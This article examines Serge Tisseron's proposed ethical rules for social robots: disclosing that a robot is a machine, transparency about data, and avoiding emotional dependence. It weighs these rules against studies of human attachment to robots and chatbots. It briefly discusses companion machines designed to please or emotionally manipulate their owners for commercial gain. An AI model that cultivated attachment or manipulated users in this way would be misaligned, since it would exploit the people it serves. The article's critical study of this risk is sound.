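# Serge Tisseron's proposed ethical rules for the design of social robots

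## What Tisseron proposed, and where he published it

The French psychiatrist and psychoanalyst Serge Tisseron has called since 2015 for ethical rules on the design of social robots, which are machines that interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or expression. He wants makers to ensure that people can always tell a robot is a machine, that users know about the data it collects, and that it does not make them dependent on its companionship. He had existing products in mind, such as Nao, a small humanoid robot that some retirement homes had already installed, and Pepper, which the Japanese group SoftBank launched in 2014.

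Tisseron was born in Valence in 1948 and worked on other subjects before robots. He submitted a thesis in the form of a comic strip in 1975, and in 1983 he deduced a family secret of Hergé, the creator of Tintin, from the albums alone, according to a profile by Université Paris Cité. He also devised the "3-6-9-12" guidelines on the ages at which parents can introduce children to screens. In an interview with Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le psychiatre Serge Tisseron lance l’alerte contre les robots*, he explained that he had worked in turn on people's relations with images, with objects and with one another. A humanoid robot combines all three, because its owner can use it like any object, give it the looks of an imagined or dead person, and talk to it as if to a human being.

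In 2013 he founded the Institut pour l'étude des relations homme-robots (IERHR), an institute for the study of human-robot relations. In a podcast discussion, he said the institute asks how machines that nobody designed to replace people may still come to replace human partners in some users' imagination. The discussion is transcribed in April's *Le robot, mon ami ?*, which is dated July 2018 although the speakers look back on the 2020 Covid lockdown. The Académie des technologies, France's national academy for technology, elected him in March 2016.

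### Asimov's laws and Tisseron's rules

The best-known rules for robots come from Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942). Vernay (2022) restates the three laws in *Il giorno in cui il mio robot mi amerà*. A robot may not harm a human being or, by doing nothing, expose one to danger. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence, as long as this conflicts with neither of the other two. Tisseron discusses the laws in his 2015 book, on pages 123 and 124 according to Vernay.

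Tisseron's rules apply to the people who design, program and sell robots, whereas Asimov's laws apply to the robot itself. Asimov's laws deal with danger and obedience, and they assume a machine that can recognise harm and understand an order. Tisseron thinks robots only simulate understanding and feeling, and his rules concern what users believe about the robot, what they disclose to it, and how much they come to need it. A companion robot could obey all three of Asimov's laws while its owner became convinced that it loved her, its manufacturer received what she confided to it, and she lost patience with her neighbours. If "harm" were defined broadly enough to cover these effects, the robot would have to judge what was good for her emotional life, and Tisseron objects that people too readily credit robots with abilities of that kind.

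Others in the French debate drew the comparison with Asimov more explicitly than Tisseron did. The host of the 2020 podcast raised the three laws with Laurence Devillers, a professor of computer science at Sorbonne Université who works on emotion detection. She replied that she had written "commandments" for social robots in an earlier book because Asimov's laws suited war. Tisseron's next contribution, in the transcript published by April, was about what parents should know before buying a smart speaker.

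Tisseron set out his rules in a book, a parliamentary hearing, newspaper articles and interviews, and the three rules given here summarize those statements. First, makers should build and advertise a robot so that its user does not forget that it is a machine. Second, they should let the user know what the robot collects and when it is connected, and give the user a way to switch it off. Third, they should not design it to become its owner's preferred companion, but should favour programs that put people in touch with one another. The wording varies between statements, and some of the stricter demands appear only once.

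### The book of 2015

Serge Tisseron published *Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera: Vers l'empathie artificielle* ("The day my robot loves me: Towards artificial empathy") with Albin Michel in 2015. Artificial empathy is a machine's ability to detect a person's emotions and respond with fitting words, tone or expressions, without feeling anything. While American philosophers were asking whether robots would one day have real intelligence or real emotions, Tisseron asked why people so readily attribute these to them, according to Papadoudi-Ros's (2018) review, *Serge Tisseron, Le Jour où mon robot m'aimera. Vers l'empathie artificielle*, which gives page numbers for its quotations.

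Most of Tisseron's design rules appear on pages 39 to 41. He would rule out robots with a human, childlike or animal appearance, and would limit the forms of attachment to them and the reciprocity they offer. He wants machines to have "less personality" and to be designed so that they are clearly tools, and he wants the user to remain "the master" of switching them on and off. On page 177, he gives the general principle behind these rules: the better machines simulate human capacities, the more important it becomes for designers to create conditions in which, as Papadoudi-Ros quotes him, "no human being can ever forget" the difference.

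Tisseron does not seem to have meant the ban on appearance literally. A literal ban would take Nao and every robot pet off the market, but in an interview about the book, he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the benefits of robotics included humanoid robots that greet hospital patients in the corridors and ask how they are.

The book warns about data collection more than it proposes rules for it. Tisseron writes that robots presented as super-servants will also be "super-informers" (*super-mouchards*), and that the danger is underestimating what a robot's programmers and maintenance services will learn about its user. He asks what controls and professional code should apply to the teams that remotely monitor robots and their users' health, but leaves the question open. A second article in the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, *Le cri d’alarme d’un psychanalyste*, lists the remedies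 he called for at the time. He wanted laws to protect personal identity, education in living with robots, and a right to the "silence of the chips", in effect a right to be free of the signals that connected objects send.

In the book, Tisseron presents the third rule as a plea for "humanising" robots (*robots humanisants*), designed to bring people together, as opposed to humanoid robots, which imitate a person. He fears that people will come to prefer robots to human beings, or even treat human beings as robots.

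Cédric Enjalbert reviewed the book for *Philosophie magazine* in September 2015. He thought some of its anecdotes were poorly supported and some of its reasoning was a slippery slope, and he objected to its warnings about a future that might never arrive. The criticism is fair for the forecasts but applies less to the design rules, since a demand such as user control over the off switch makes sense for robots already on sale.

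### The parliamentary hearing of December 2015

Tisseron presented the rules in their most practical form on 10 December 2015, at a half-day public hearing held by OPECST, the French parliament's office for evaluating scientific and technological choices. The office held the hearing after the chair of the National Assembly's law committee asked it to look into robots, and it gave each speaker at most seven minutes. *Les robots et la loi* (Le Déaut and Sido, 2016) contains the full record. Senator Bruno Sido, who was chairing at the time, introduced Tisseron as a speaker on threats to privacy, "robot-dependence" and how to prevent both.

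Tisseron told the hearing that a robot is a machine with some equivalent of our sense organs, a program, and parts that act on the world, so a robot vacuum cleaner counts as well as an android. On the first rule, he asked Parliament to think about the danger of misleading advertisements, such as SoftBank's slogan presenting Pepper as a robot with a heart. He also asked that there always be a reminder that robots remain "machines for simulating" (*des machines à simuler*), "at least for the next twenty to thirty years". He thus left open what might be true of robots in the 2040s, and was more cautious than when he told Le Quotidien du Médecin that they would always be simulating machines.

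Tisseron then asked for a visible and accessible button to switch the robot off. Makers at the time put it behind the robot's neck, where a person in a wheelchair or in bed could hardly reach it. He wanted the law to recognise disconnection as a right, and he wanted users to be able to tell whether the robot is connected, "for example by the colour of its eyes". He also asked makers not to overdramatise shutdown. When Pepper was switched off, its head dropped onto its chest and its body went limp, which he thought would frighten an elderly owner out of ever switching it off again.

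An engineer could build these requirements and an inspector could check them, but his remarks about data at the hearing could not be applied in this way. He called the transfer of personal data to manufacturers inevitable, because they need the data to repair and improve their machines, and concluded only that "important work" was needed to determine what would become of the data. The connection light was the closest he came that day to a rule of openness. It would show users that data may be leaving the house, but not which data or who receives them.

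On dependence, he wrote that designers should conceive robots as "mediators and not substitutes". He contrasted two families of programs. One would make the robot a kind of television, with every application a person might want for passing the time alone, while the other would encourage ties and communication between people. He used the nickname "Nutella" robots for those that companies design to please their owners for commercial ends. He closed by asking that children learn programming early and have the chance to build robots themselves.

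This list omits the ban on human, childlike and animal appearance that he had published only months before, and his suggestion about eye colour presupposes a robot with a face. He may have left the ban out for lack of time, but his 2018 article omits it too. By then he was asking for reminders of the machine's limits instead of a machine that does not resemble a living thing.

### From robots to talking machines

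Over the following years, Tisseron filled in parts of the scheme. In an interview published by Université Paris Cité after his election to the academy, he said a humanising robot would search the web for people in the neighbourhood who share its owner's interests, remind the owner of relatives' birthdays and help choose presents for them. He conceded that this model was less commercial than a robot that keeps its owner entertained, and that manufacturers would probably choose the entertaining one, but he answered that buyers could refuse it. This is a weak sanction, given his own view that the entertaining robot will be more gratifying than human company.

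On another page from the same university, also by him and undated, he sorted the safeguards into legal, technical and educational ones. The legal ones include the firmest version of his demand about advertising, a ban on advertisements that present robots as having emotions. The technical ones include a new idea for the first rule, that makers could give robots transparent casings so that seeing the mechanism would remind users they are dealing with a machine. He also mentioned a test being prepared to identify the people best suited to using robots, because someone who feels too much empathy for a robot finds it harder to command or replace.

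In 2018 Tisseron published the book *Petit traité de cyberpsychologie*, in which he placed this work in a field he now called cyberpsychology, the psychology of people's relations with digital machines. The subtitle is a warning against taking robots for messiahs. On 9 October 2018 he published an opinion piece in the Swiss daily *Le Temps*, *Le robot doit rester un outil comme un autre* ("The robot must remain a tool like any other"). In it he names four risks: people may forget the programmer behind the machine and confide in it too freely; their inner life may grow poorer through contact with its simplified expressions; they may believe it can suffer and endanger themselves to protect it; and they may come to prefer predictable robots to unpredictable human beings, to the point of "robot dependence" (*robot dépendance*).

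The article also contains a principle that goes beyond design and applies more to hospitals and schools than to manufacturers. Robots should replace people only in tasks that involve no dealings with other people, especially dangerous, dirty and repetitive ones. In work that involves a relationship, such as care or teaching, the robot should help the professional do the work better. The other measures are familiar and described only briefly. Legislators should protect privacy and free choice and support retraining for workers, and technical measures should "recall the limits of the machine" and make it easier to switch off. Children should learn to program robots and take them apart from primary school on.

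*L'Emprise insidieuse des machines parlantes* ("The insidious hold of talking machines"), published in 2020, widened Tisseron's subject to any machine that speaks, including robots, smart speakers and phone assistants. He also refined the first rule in a note he added to the transcript that April published. He wrote that the risk was that people would feel as much at ease with these machines as with family, not that they would mistake them for human beings. People would therefore fail to look critically at the machines' attempts to manipulate them. If he is right, a label reading "this is a machine" will not be enough, because users already know that.

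In the same discussion he stated the rule on data more plainly than he had before parliament, saying that parents who buy a connected speaker must know how it can take their data, sometimes without their noticing. He extended his age markers for screens to talking machines, which he considered unsuitable for children under three and probably under six. He compared robotics with the car industry of 1920, when nobody worried about making the passenger compartment safe, and argued that the state should not leave robots to their makers as it had left cars to theirs for fifty years. *Cinq concepts fondamentaux de la cyberpsychologie*, an academic article also from 2020, covers the theory. In it he argues that conversational machines that take over the language of intimacy will change what counts as private life, and that some digital technologies will hinder self-regulation, so psychologists will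 have to rethink what they call addiction.

By 2022 he was apparently seeking binding rules at a higher level. An audience member at his talk at the business school INSEAD on 27 January 2022 wrote in Lycée François 1er's *Des écrans aux machines parlantes* (2022) that Tisseron had made proposals at European level for a code of ethics to be imposed on manufacturers and the big technology companies. The account doesn't give the code's articles or name the body that received it, so it is evidence of little more than what he wanted.

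*Machines maternelles: Quand l'IA prend soin de nous* ("When AI takes care of us") followed in 2026. By then chatbots had given millions of people the conversational partner he had expected from robots. In a September 2026 interview with Élucid, *Les IA sont plus dangereuses que les écrans et les réseaux sociaux*, he recalled that he had written the 2020 book as a warning, because a voice creates the illusion of a human presence and people might become as attached to such machines as to other people, or more so. He argued that social networks depend mainly on their users' attention, whereas the new machines create an economy of attachment. He now wants society to treat artificial intelligence as a common good, which concerns who controls the machines and who benefits from them, and cannot be achieved through design features such as a switch or transparent casing.

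## The rule that a robot must make clear it is a machine

Tisseron's first rule is that makers should tell users that the robot is a machine, remind them of this while they use it, give it a body that does not pass for a living being, and stop advertising it as something that has feelings. A company can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. In its slogan for Pepper, as Tisseron quoted it, SoftBank called the product a robot and said in the same sentence that it had a heart.

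### What each demand asks of a maker

Tisseron spends little time on the statement that a robot is a machine. In a note he added to the debate that April transcribed, he wrote that people are not stupid enough to think a talking machine is human. Telling people they are talking to a machine is more useful on the telephone or in a text chat, where they can't see it, than in a living room with a robot.

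Tisseron wants users to be constantly reminded that a robot is a machine. In a parliamentary hearing recorded by Le Déaut and Sido, he said that without this reminder people would first idealise robots, then demonise them, and finally reject them because they felt deceived. He did not say how often the reminder should come, or whether the robot should speak it, display it or carry it on a label.

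In his 2015 book, Tisseron ruled out human, childlike and animal appearance for robots, and he later suggested a transparent casing to Université Paris Cité. His concern with the robot's body also extends to small design choices that affect how far people trust it. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that a masculine voice gives an impression of competence and that a small chin invites the user to take the robot's opinion into account. The patient gradually forgets that the adviser is a mass-produced machine connected to its designer.

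Tisseron applied the same reasoning to the way Pepper slumps when switched off, which he compared to a heart attack. He said an old woman who saw it at bedtime would feel she was watching her own death. Geoffrey Delcroix of the CNIL, the French data protection authority, spoke next and worried that makers might dramatise the end of data collection in the same way. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, similarly recommends that a chatbot express no jealousy, neediness or distress when its user leaves. It also warns designers that a stable personality and emotional expressions can intensify attachment. Tisseron made a similar point when he asked for machines with "less personality".

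Tisseron is most severe about advertising. In his book he attacks the slogan "emotional robot has empathy", which accompanied a European project begun in 2006 to build robots that read and answer human emotions. In the passage Papadoudi-Ros quotes, he called it more than a lie, "a poison" that pushes people to confuse human and machine. Speaking to parliament, he gave another example, the logo of a company called Robotcare, which shows a robot with a large red heart. In the 2020 debate he described an early advertisement for Amazon's Alexa speaker in which children spend the day with only the speaker for company and their father appears at bedtime.

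An authority could enforce a ban on such advertising without inspecting the robots, but it would have to decide what counts as a claim about feelings. In French, saying that someone "has heart" means that they are kind or generous, so SoftBank could defend its slogan as a figure of speech.

### The argument and its premises

The four demands all rest on the argument that people attribute intentions and feelings to whatever moves or speaks. Knowing that a machine feels nothing does not stop them from acting as if it did. They may therefore take risks for its sake or trust it more than they should, so its makers ought to weaken the impression that it is alive, not strengthen it.

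Tisseron told parliament that human beings survived only because they read intentions into everything that moved, whether an animal looking their way or leaves stirring. He noticed the same habit in the way owners say that a robot vacuum cleaner "searches", "hesitates" and "finds". In retirement homes that had a Nao robot, elderly women knitted clothes for it.

Nobody could show that survival depended on this habit alone, but the argument requires only that the habit exists, and there is good evidence that it does. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people attributed emotions to moving abstract shapes and even to a moving stick. Infants follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's. Adults felt more sympathy for a robot in distress when it was a physical machine than a character on a screen.

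Tisseron uses the term "cognitive dissonance" for the premise about knowledge, that people can know one thing and act on another. In a 2018 article in *Le Temps*, he credits Joseph Weizenbaum with identifying it in the 1960s. The description is sound, but the name is wrong. The psychologist Leon Festinger used "cognitive dissonance" in 1957 for the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with one another or with their conduct. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. This readiness to find understanding in a program's output is usually called the ELIZA effect. Neither the effect nor the behaviour Tisseron describes requires discomfort,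 and he worries about how comfortably people can act against what they know.

Users of current chatbots report the same thing. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 35-year-old man admitted to "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew what it was. Some users of Replika, a companion chatbot, felt morally responsible for it whether or not they thought it had human abilities.

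The evidence on consequences is uneven. Tisseron did not cite a case, at the hearing or in *Le Temps*, of an owner who had put herself in danger to protect a robot. There is more evidence that people trust robots too much. In experiments that Berzuk and colleagues collect, people poured orange juice over a plant because a robot told them to, and followed a robot the wrong way in a simulated evacuation. Another robot got people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Berzuk and colleagues caution, however, that scientists often script and stage such studies to produce an exaggerated effect.

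The premise that people already know a robot is a machine also weakens the rule, since a notice tells them nothing new. On informed consent, Berzuk and colleagues similarly conclude that users may be unable to make a meaningful decision "no matter how informed they are". Tisseron's argument therefore supports changing robots' bodies and advertisements, which create the impression of life, more than it supports notices and reminders, which only contradict that impression.

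### Soldiers and widows

Tisseron's favourite example of attachment concerns American soldiers who work with bomb-disposal robots. He told parliament that the soldiers became seriously depressed when a robot was damaged, and that some gave military honours to robots beyond repair. In 2020 he added that some soldiers wanted the same machine back, with the same serial number, whatever the repair cost.

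He named no study, but the example closely resembles doctoral research at the University of Washington. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) held one-to-one, semi-structured interviews with 23 bomb-disposal personnel, who came from every branch of the military according to Nature World News (2013). They told her that their first reaction to losing a robot was anger at the loss of expensive equipment, though some also described feeling loss, as Business Insider reported. They would add "poor little guy", or say that they had held a funeral. Some painted a name on the robot's side. They denied that any of this affected their decisions to send a robot into danger. Carpenter was less sure, and warned in PBS's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* that emotional attachment "will affect your decision-making". The military honours are less well sourced.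 PBS added to its article a Reddit user's story about a robot that received a 21-gun salute.

These interviews support a weaker claim than Tisseron's. Anger and sadness are less severe than serious depression, and 23 interviews are too few to show how common such feelings are. Soldiers also have professional reasons to deny that sentiment affects their judgement, so their denial is not conclusive either. The personnel accepted that the robots were tools but often gave them human or animal traits. When Carpenter asked why, their explanations included team dynamics, loneliness, boredom and humour, so a funeral for a robot may be partly a joke.

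The example suggests that Tisseron's demand about bodies would not always prevent attachment, though he did not discuss this. He described these machines as a box on tracks with an arm and a camera, without eyes or a voice. They already meet his ban on human, childlike and animal appearance, yet soldiers grew fond of them. Shared danger and long use seem to have been enough. A transparent casing might make a companion robot less lifelike, but it would not remove those causes.

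His other case is even harder for the rule to address. He told parliament that in some experiments, widows gave the humanoid robot Romeo their dead husbands' first names. He gave no study, number or place, so the case works better as a test of the rule than as evidence for it. A woman who names a robot after her husband knows that he is dead and that Romeo is a robot, so a notice would tell her nothing new. A reminder might interrupt a consolation she had chosen, and a ban on certain advertisements would come too late. Only changing the machine itself, so that it had no face or voice to name, would affect what she was doing, and it is not obvious that anyone should prevent it.

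Chatbots have made this kind of attachment easier to observe. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) examines online posts about Character.AI, a service where people talk to artificial characters. Emotional attachment appeared in 4,432 posts, about a fifth of the total. Some users worked through grief with chatbots that stood in for people who had died. Others found it painful that the chatbot was artificial, which suggests that they had not forgotten this.

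### Devillers's objections and Tisseron's reply

Laurence Devillers, the computer scientist who debated with Tisseron, had spent years watching people use such machines. Their discussion took place in the summer of 2020; the date in the transcript is wrong.

She objected that users are rarely confused. She had run many interactions with elderly people in care homes, people with disabilities, and younger users, and had seen "not much confusion" with humanity. Instead, she saw them projecting deliberately, as a child does with a teddy bear or a man with his car. Deliberate projection also describes the widows better than confusion does. She added that people could learn to expose a machine by leading it into saying something incongruous.

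She also complained that frightening talk fascinates audiences and makes them forget how limited the machines of the day were, since they did not understand what people told them and had no emotions. She wanted the public to try the machines out and lose their fear of them. But she also thought machines that speak could manipulate people by pressing them to answer before they had time to reason, and she wanted manufacturers to explain what their products could do and who profited from them. She praised a Californian disclosure law and wanted one for Europe. That wish is in some tension with her view that people are seldom confused, though less so if the law mainly protects people who cannot see what they are talking to.

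Tisseron answered that he was anticipating risks, not spreading fear, but he dropped the claim she had attacked. He said that people have one system for judging whether something is alive and has its own aims, and that this system does not mislead them about robots. They use another system, which is fast and intuitive, to decide whether to admit something to their circle of relationships, and he said talking machines will pass that test. He therefore warns about people's familiarity with robots rather than the risk that they will mistake robots for living things. When the host asked how this differed from fondness for an old car, he replied that the car did not yet talk to its owner.

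The reply is convincing, but it means the rule must also keep users from becoming too familiar with a robot. A maker can prove that it told users they were dealing with a machine, but it is much harder to say when a user has become too familiar with one, or how a product should prevent it.

### Labels, reminders and attachment

Experiments since 2025, nearly all with chatbots instead of robots, have provided better evidence on this disagreement. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative of them, two randomised studies with 492 students aged 18 to 35. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers had been prepared in advance, either by real people or by PaLM 2, a Google language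 model already several generations old, which answered as invented student characters.

When the students believed that every partner was human, the personal questions left them feeling closer to the language model (4.48 on the closeness scale) than to the real people (3.85). The model's characters disclosed more about themselves, and the students disclosed more in return. Of the 359 people recruited for that study, the researchers excluded only six for doubting that the exchange was live. These results cast doubt on Devillers's assurance that people can detect such a system, although the students could not ask their own questions.

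The second study tested the label by telling some students that they would be talking to an AI and others that they would be talking to a person, regardless of which was true. Closeness was 3.72 under the AI label and 4.17 under the human label, a small effect. Students who saw the AI label also wrote answers about 8 per cent shorter. But their closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation, against 1.2 points under the human label, and their answers were just as rich in words about themselves, their feelings and their relationships. One short text conversation with healthy young people cannot show what a label does after months with a robot, but the result is consistent with Tisseron's premise about knowledge.

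Other studies also find that an AI is rated lower when it is identified as one. In earlier research reviewed in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants read AI-written replies under random labels and rated those labelled as human more empathetic. In *CompanionSim* (2026), a study built on synthetic conversations, chatbots that mentioned being an AI scored lower on likability and on cognitive trust, which is confidence in a partner's competence. These statements are not listed among those that lowered affective, or emotional, trust. If this pattern holds for real users, reminding them that they are talking to a machine would reduce the risk that they follow its advice too readily more than the risk that they grow fond of it.

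How human a machine seems may matter more than what its makers call it. In *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot* (Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on closeness with language models, people's reactions depended on how good and how human-like they found the replies. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people, some of whom talked to Replika, for 21 days. Those who humanised it more reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. The study did not assign people to humanise it, so the link may partly reflect what they already wanted from the chatbot. Both results support Tisseron's demand for a less lifelike design more than his demand for reminders.

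Tisseron's demand about advertising presupposes that the way people describe a robot changes how others treat it, and there is some evidence that it does. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 287 children aged six to nine identical-looking humanoid robots and varied only the abilities they attributed to them. From the age of seven or eight, the children judged the robots differently according to the description. However, they did not simply trust a feeling robot more. On factual questions they preferred one that could think and perceive, and on social questions they had no such preference. A slogan about a robot's heart may therefore give it less authority than Tisseron fears.

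Correcting a misleading impression has modest effects. In *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), an explanatory notice beside promotional-style videos made viewers 2.9 percentage points better at telling whether someone was controlling the robot remotely. The whole gain came from videos in which someone was controlling it. A notice ought to work best on a factual matter like this, which viewers could not see for themselves.

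In an opinion paper of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human may harm the people they are supposed to protect. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, their argument starts from studies in which people in relationships with chatbots already knew that their companions were not human. Many confide in a chatbot because, unlike a person, it will not judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. A reminder could therefore strengthen the bond. It could also make an isolated person lonelier by drawing attention to the fact that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. In the worst case, the two researchers fear, it could encourage suicidal thoughts of leaving this world to join the chatbot.

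They offer this as a risk and have not measured how often it occurs. They do not reject reminders altogether. They expect less harm in conversations with little emotional weight, and Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, reports that they want research on the best wording and on how reminders affect emotional dependence. Laestadius also wants to know when a system should pause the reminders. Tisseron had asked parliament for a constant reminder. He was thinking mainly of elderly people living alone, who are among those who could find it hardest to bear.

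## The rules on personal data and on dependence

Tisseron's second rule concerns the information a robot passes on about its owner, and his third concerns the owner's dependence on the robot. He links the two because he thinks people confide most in machines they are fond of.

### Why a companion robot reports to its maker

Tisseron told parliament that robots need to send data to their makers for repairs and improvements, and he told Université Paris Cité that they also need to do so to learn. A single robot cannot process everything it records, so it constantly sends its recordings to remote servers. The servers send back solutions, which become available to every robot of the same model. He said an owner is therefore always dealing with "a community of robots" rather than a single one.

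This shows only that some data has to leave the house. An engineer repairing a faulty arm needs the motor's records but doesn't need what the owner said about her daughter. Shared learning requires more data, since speech recognition improves with recordings of speech, but a maker could ask for those separately and still repair the robot of an owner who refused. Tisseron called the transfer inevitable and so did not consider which purposes justify transferring which data.

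Some robots cannot work without sending their owner's words outside the home. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) tested BOCCO emo, a small Japanese communication robot, with older people living alone. The robot sent their voice messages to trained operators, who worked in shifts day and night and wrote the replies it spoke, so different people answered through what sounded like one companion.

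According to *Le Quotidien du Médecin*, Tisseron thinks the danger grows as owners accept or even love the robot, because they then tell it their feelings, weaknesses and illnesses. The robot's advice on healthy living can also turn into orders. In *Le Temps*, Tisseron wrote that trust would lead people to give more and more information to companies that often care only about their shareholders' profits. He cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy at the centre of a scandal over political advertisements tailored to the interests and personalities of tens of millions of Americans. The scandal shows that companies will exploit personal data, although it did not depend on people's affection for a machine.

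The link between a machine's manner and what people tell it has better support. In the experiments by Kleinert and colleagues, students disclosed more to a partner that disclosed more about itself. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) cites earlier research in which human-like features led people to give away more data. Both findings concern how human the partner seemed, which may affect disclosure even before the user feels any affection.

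### The switch and the connection light

Tisseron never specified who should decide what happens to the data, or how much say the owner should have. He was more specific in demanding an off switch within the owner's reach and a sign, such as eye colour, that the robot is connected.

The switch is the stronger demand, because it protects owners who don't know what the robot records. But if it turns off the whole machine, owners must choose between privacy and the robot's help. BOCCO emo, for example, reminded its users to take their medicine, eat and keep appointments. An owner who wanted to talk privately with a visitor would have to give up these reminders during the visit and remember to switch the robot on again. A separate control for the network would be better if the robot could still do something useful offline. Tisseron did not ask for one at the hearing, and his own account of robots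 that depend on remote servers suggests that an offline robot would do little.

The connection sign has a similar weakness. If robots are connected all the time, as Tisseron expected, their eyes will almost never change colour and owners will stop noticing the colour. A robot could also record while offline and send the recording later, so the "disconnected" colour would not guarantee privacy. Owners would learn more from a light showing that the microphone or camera was on.

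### What openness achieves once the owner is attached

Tisseron's account of attachment raises a problem for any rule that relies on informing owners about data collection, because attached owners would have stopped thinking about the subject by the time they received a notice. He told Université Paris Cité that makers might give each robot a random personality when its owner first switched it on, making it more patient, more authoritarian or more playful. Owners would then more readily see it as having its own identity, and might completely forget that it was sending their personal data to the manufacturer in real time.

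People do weigh such information before they own a robot. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026), a paper on a companion robot that does not speak, notes that older adults commonly worry about robots' sensors and about who handles their data. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes interviews with 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a talking companion robot. The interviewees valued the company it might offer but worried about privacy and about it replacing human contact. Openness is therefore most useful when someone is choosing a robot in a shop or a family is deciding whether to accept one.

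After that it mainly helps other people, such as a regulator, a care home or a son who looks after his mother's affairs. But a son who inspects the robot's records may read what his mother told it in confidence. Limits on what companies may do with the data avoid this problem, because they protect even owners who pay no attention. Tisseron moved towards such limits in 2018, when he cited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a defence against manipulation.

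### Company that asks for nothing

The rule on dependence starts from a comparison with mobile phones. Le Déaut and Sido record Tisseron saying that phones have made people much less tolerant of waiting, and that robots could make them much less tolerant of one another. The "Nutella" robots he warned of would seem more accommodating than people because they would always talk about their owner and never about themselves. In *Le Temps* he wrote that people might come to regard the robot as a desirable model for human beings, and expect their friends to be as available, predictable and reliable as robots.

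Such a robot would plausibly be undemanding company, but it is more doubtful that its owner would lose patience with people. Radio and novels are undemanding too, and they are not generally thought to make their audiences intolerant. Tisseron would presumably answer, as he did about cars, that a novel does not address its reader by name. Experiments would be needed to find out whether that difference matters.

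He also thinks manufacturers will profit from this preference. He told Université Paris Cité that a robot that is its owner's favourite companion would be an excellent way to sell the owner things. In 2026 he developed this point with the phrase "economy of attachment". By Élucid's account, he sees this economy as based on extreme personalisation of what companies offer, and thinks it makes artificial intelligence the most terrifying form of soft power ever invented, with physical robots close behind. A social network sells advertisers its users' time, but a company that has its customers' affection can also use their trust. Together with his earlier remarks about confidences, these ideas imply a loop in which affection brings in data, the company uses the data to fit the machine more closely to its owner, and the closer fit increases the affection.

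### The humanising robot and the two children

Tisseron's alternative is the humanising robot, which searches for neighbours who share its owner's interests. He conceded that it would sell less well, but this matters less because he also said that makers could combine this kind of program with the entertaining kind. A robot could play chess with its owner and then suggest a chess player who lives two streets away.

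This example is in tension with his concern about data. To introduce the owner to the chess player, the robot or its maker needs data on both people's interests and roughly where they live, and must tell at least one of them about the other. A company could ask for both people's consent first. Still, a robot that brings people together may have to share more about its owner than one that only keeps the owner company.

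In support of the humanising robot, Tisseron told parliament that studies had shown that one child alone with a Nao robot or a computer works a little better, while two children sharing a Nao work much better. He named no study, and none matching his description has been found. Rossi, Orsenigo and colleagues (2024), in *From learning machines to teaching robots*, a systematic review of Nao's educational use with children, found that research on its effects was still limited nine years after he spoke. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Collaborative Learning with Nao Robots* project, pairs of pupils teach a robot mathematics. The project's page says earlier work had looked at either groups of people or one person with a machine, and presents the combination as something still to investigate.

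Even if the result is real, the study would need to include pairs of children without a robot before it could support the rule. Two children may learn better than one because they explain things to each other, whether or not they have a robot. The result would also be about schoolwork, while Tisseron worries about whose company people prefer.

### Measuring dependence

Researchers disagree on what to measure. In October 2026 Atlantico's *Jusqu'où vont réellement les relations entre IA et intelligence artificielle ?* asked whether finding comfort in a chatbot and feeling distress when it disappears are enough to count as real attachment, and reported that much remained uncertain. Tisseron defines robot dependence as a preference for the machine over people. That preference and distress at a robot's absence can each occur without the other.

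The largest trial uses the other definition. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5 by asking participants about distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. It measured loneliness, time spent with other people and compulsive use separately. The trial covered only chatbots. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to conversations on personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

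People who used the chatbot longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, after adjusting for their starting levels. This fits Tisseron's account, but the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Across all conditions, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out holidays or the season as the cause. Average dependence was low, at 1.45 after the first week, and average use was little more than five minutes a day.

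The results for voice fit poorly with Tisseron's expectation that talking machines encourage attachment. For the same amount of use, people who talked to the engaging voice were less dependent than those who typed. However, they also used it for longer, about six minutes a day compared with just over four for text, and the advantage of voice faded with heavy use. Personal conversations, which would be expected to create the strongest attachment, were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones.

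### Chatbots that object when the user leaves

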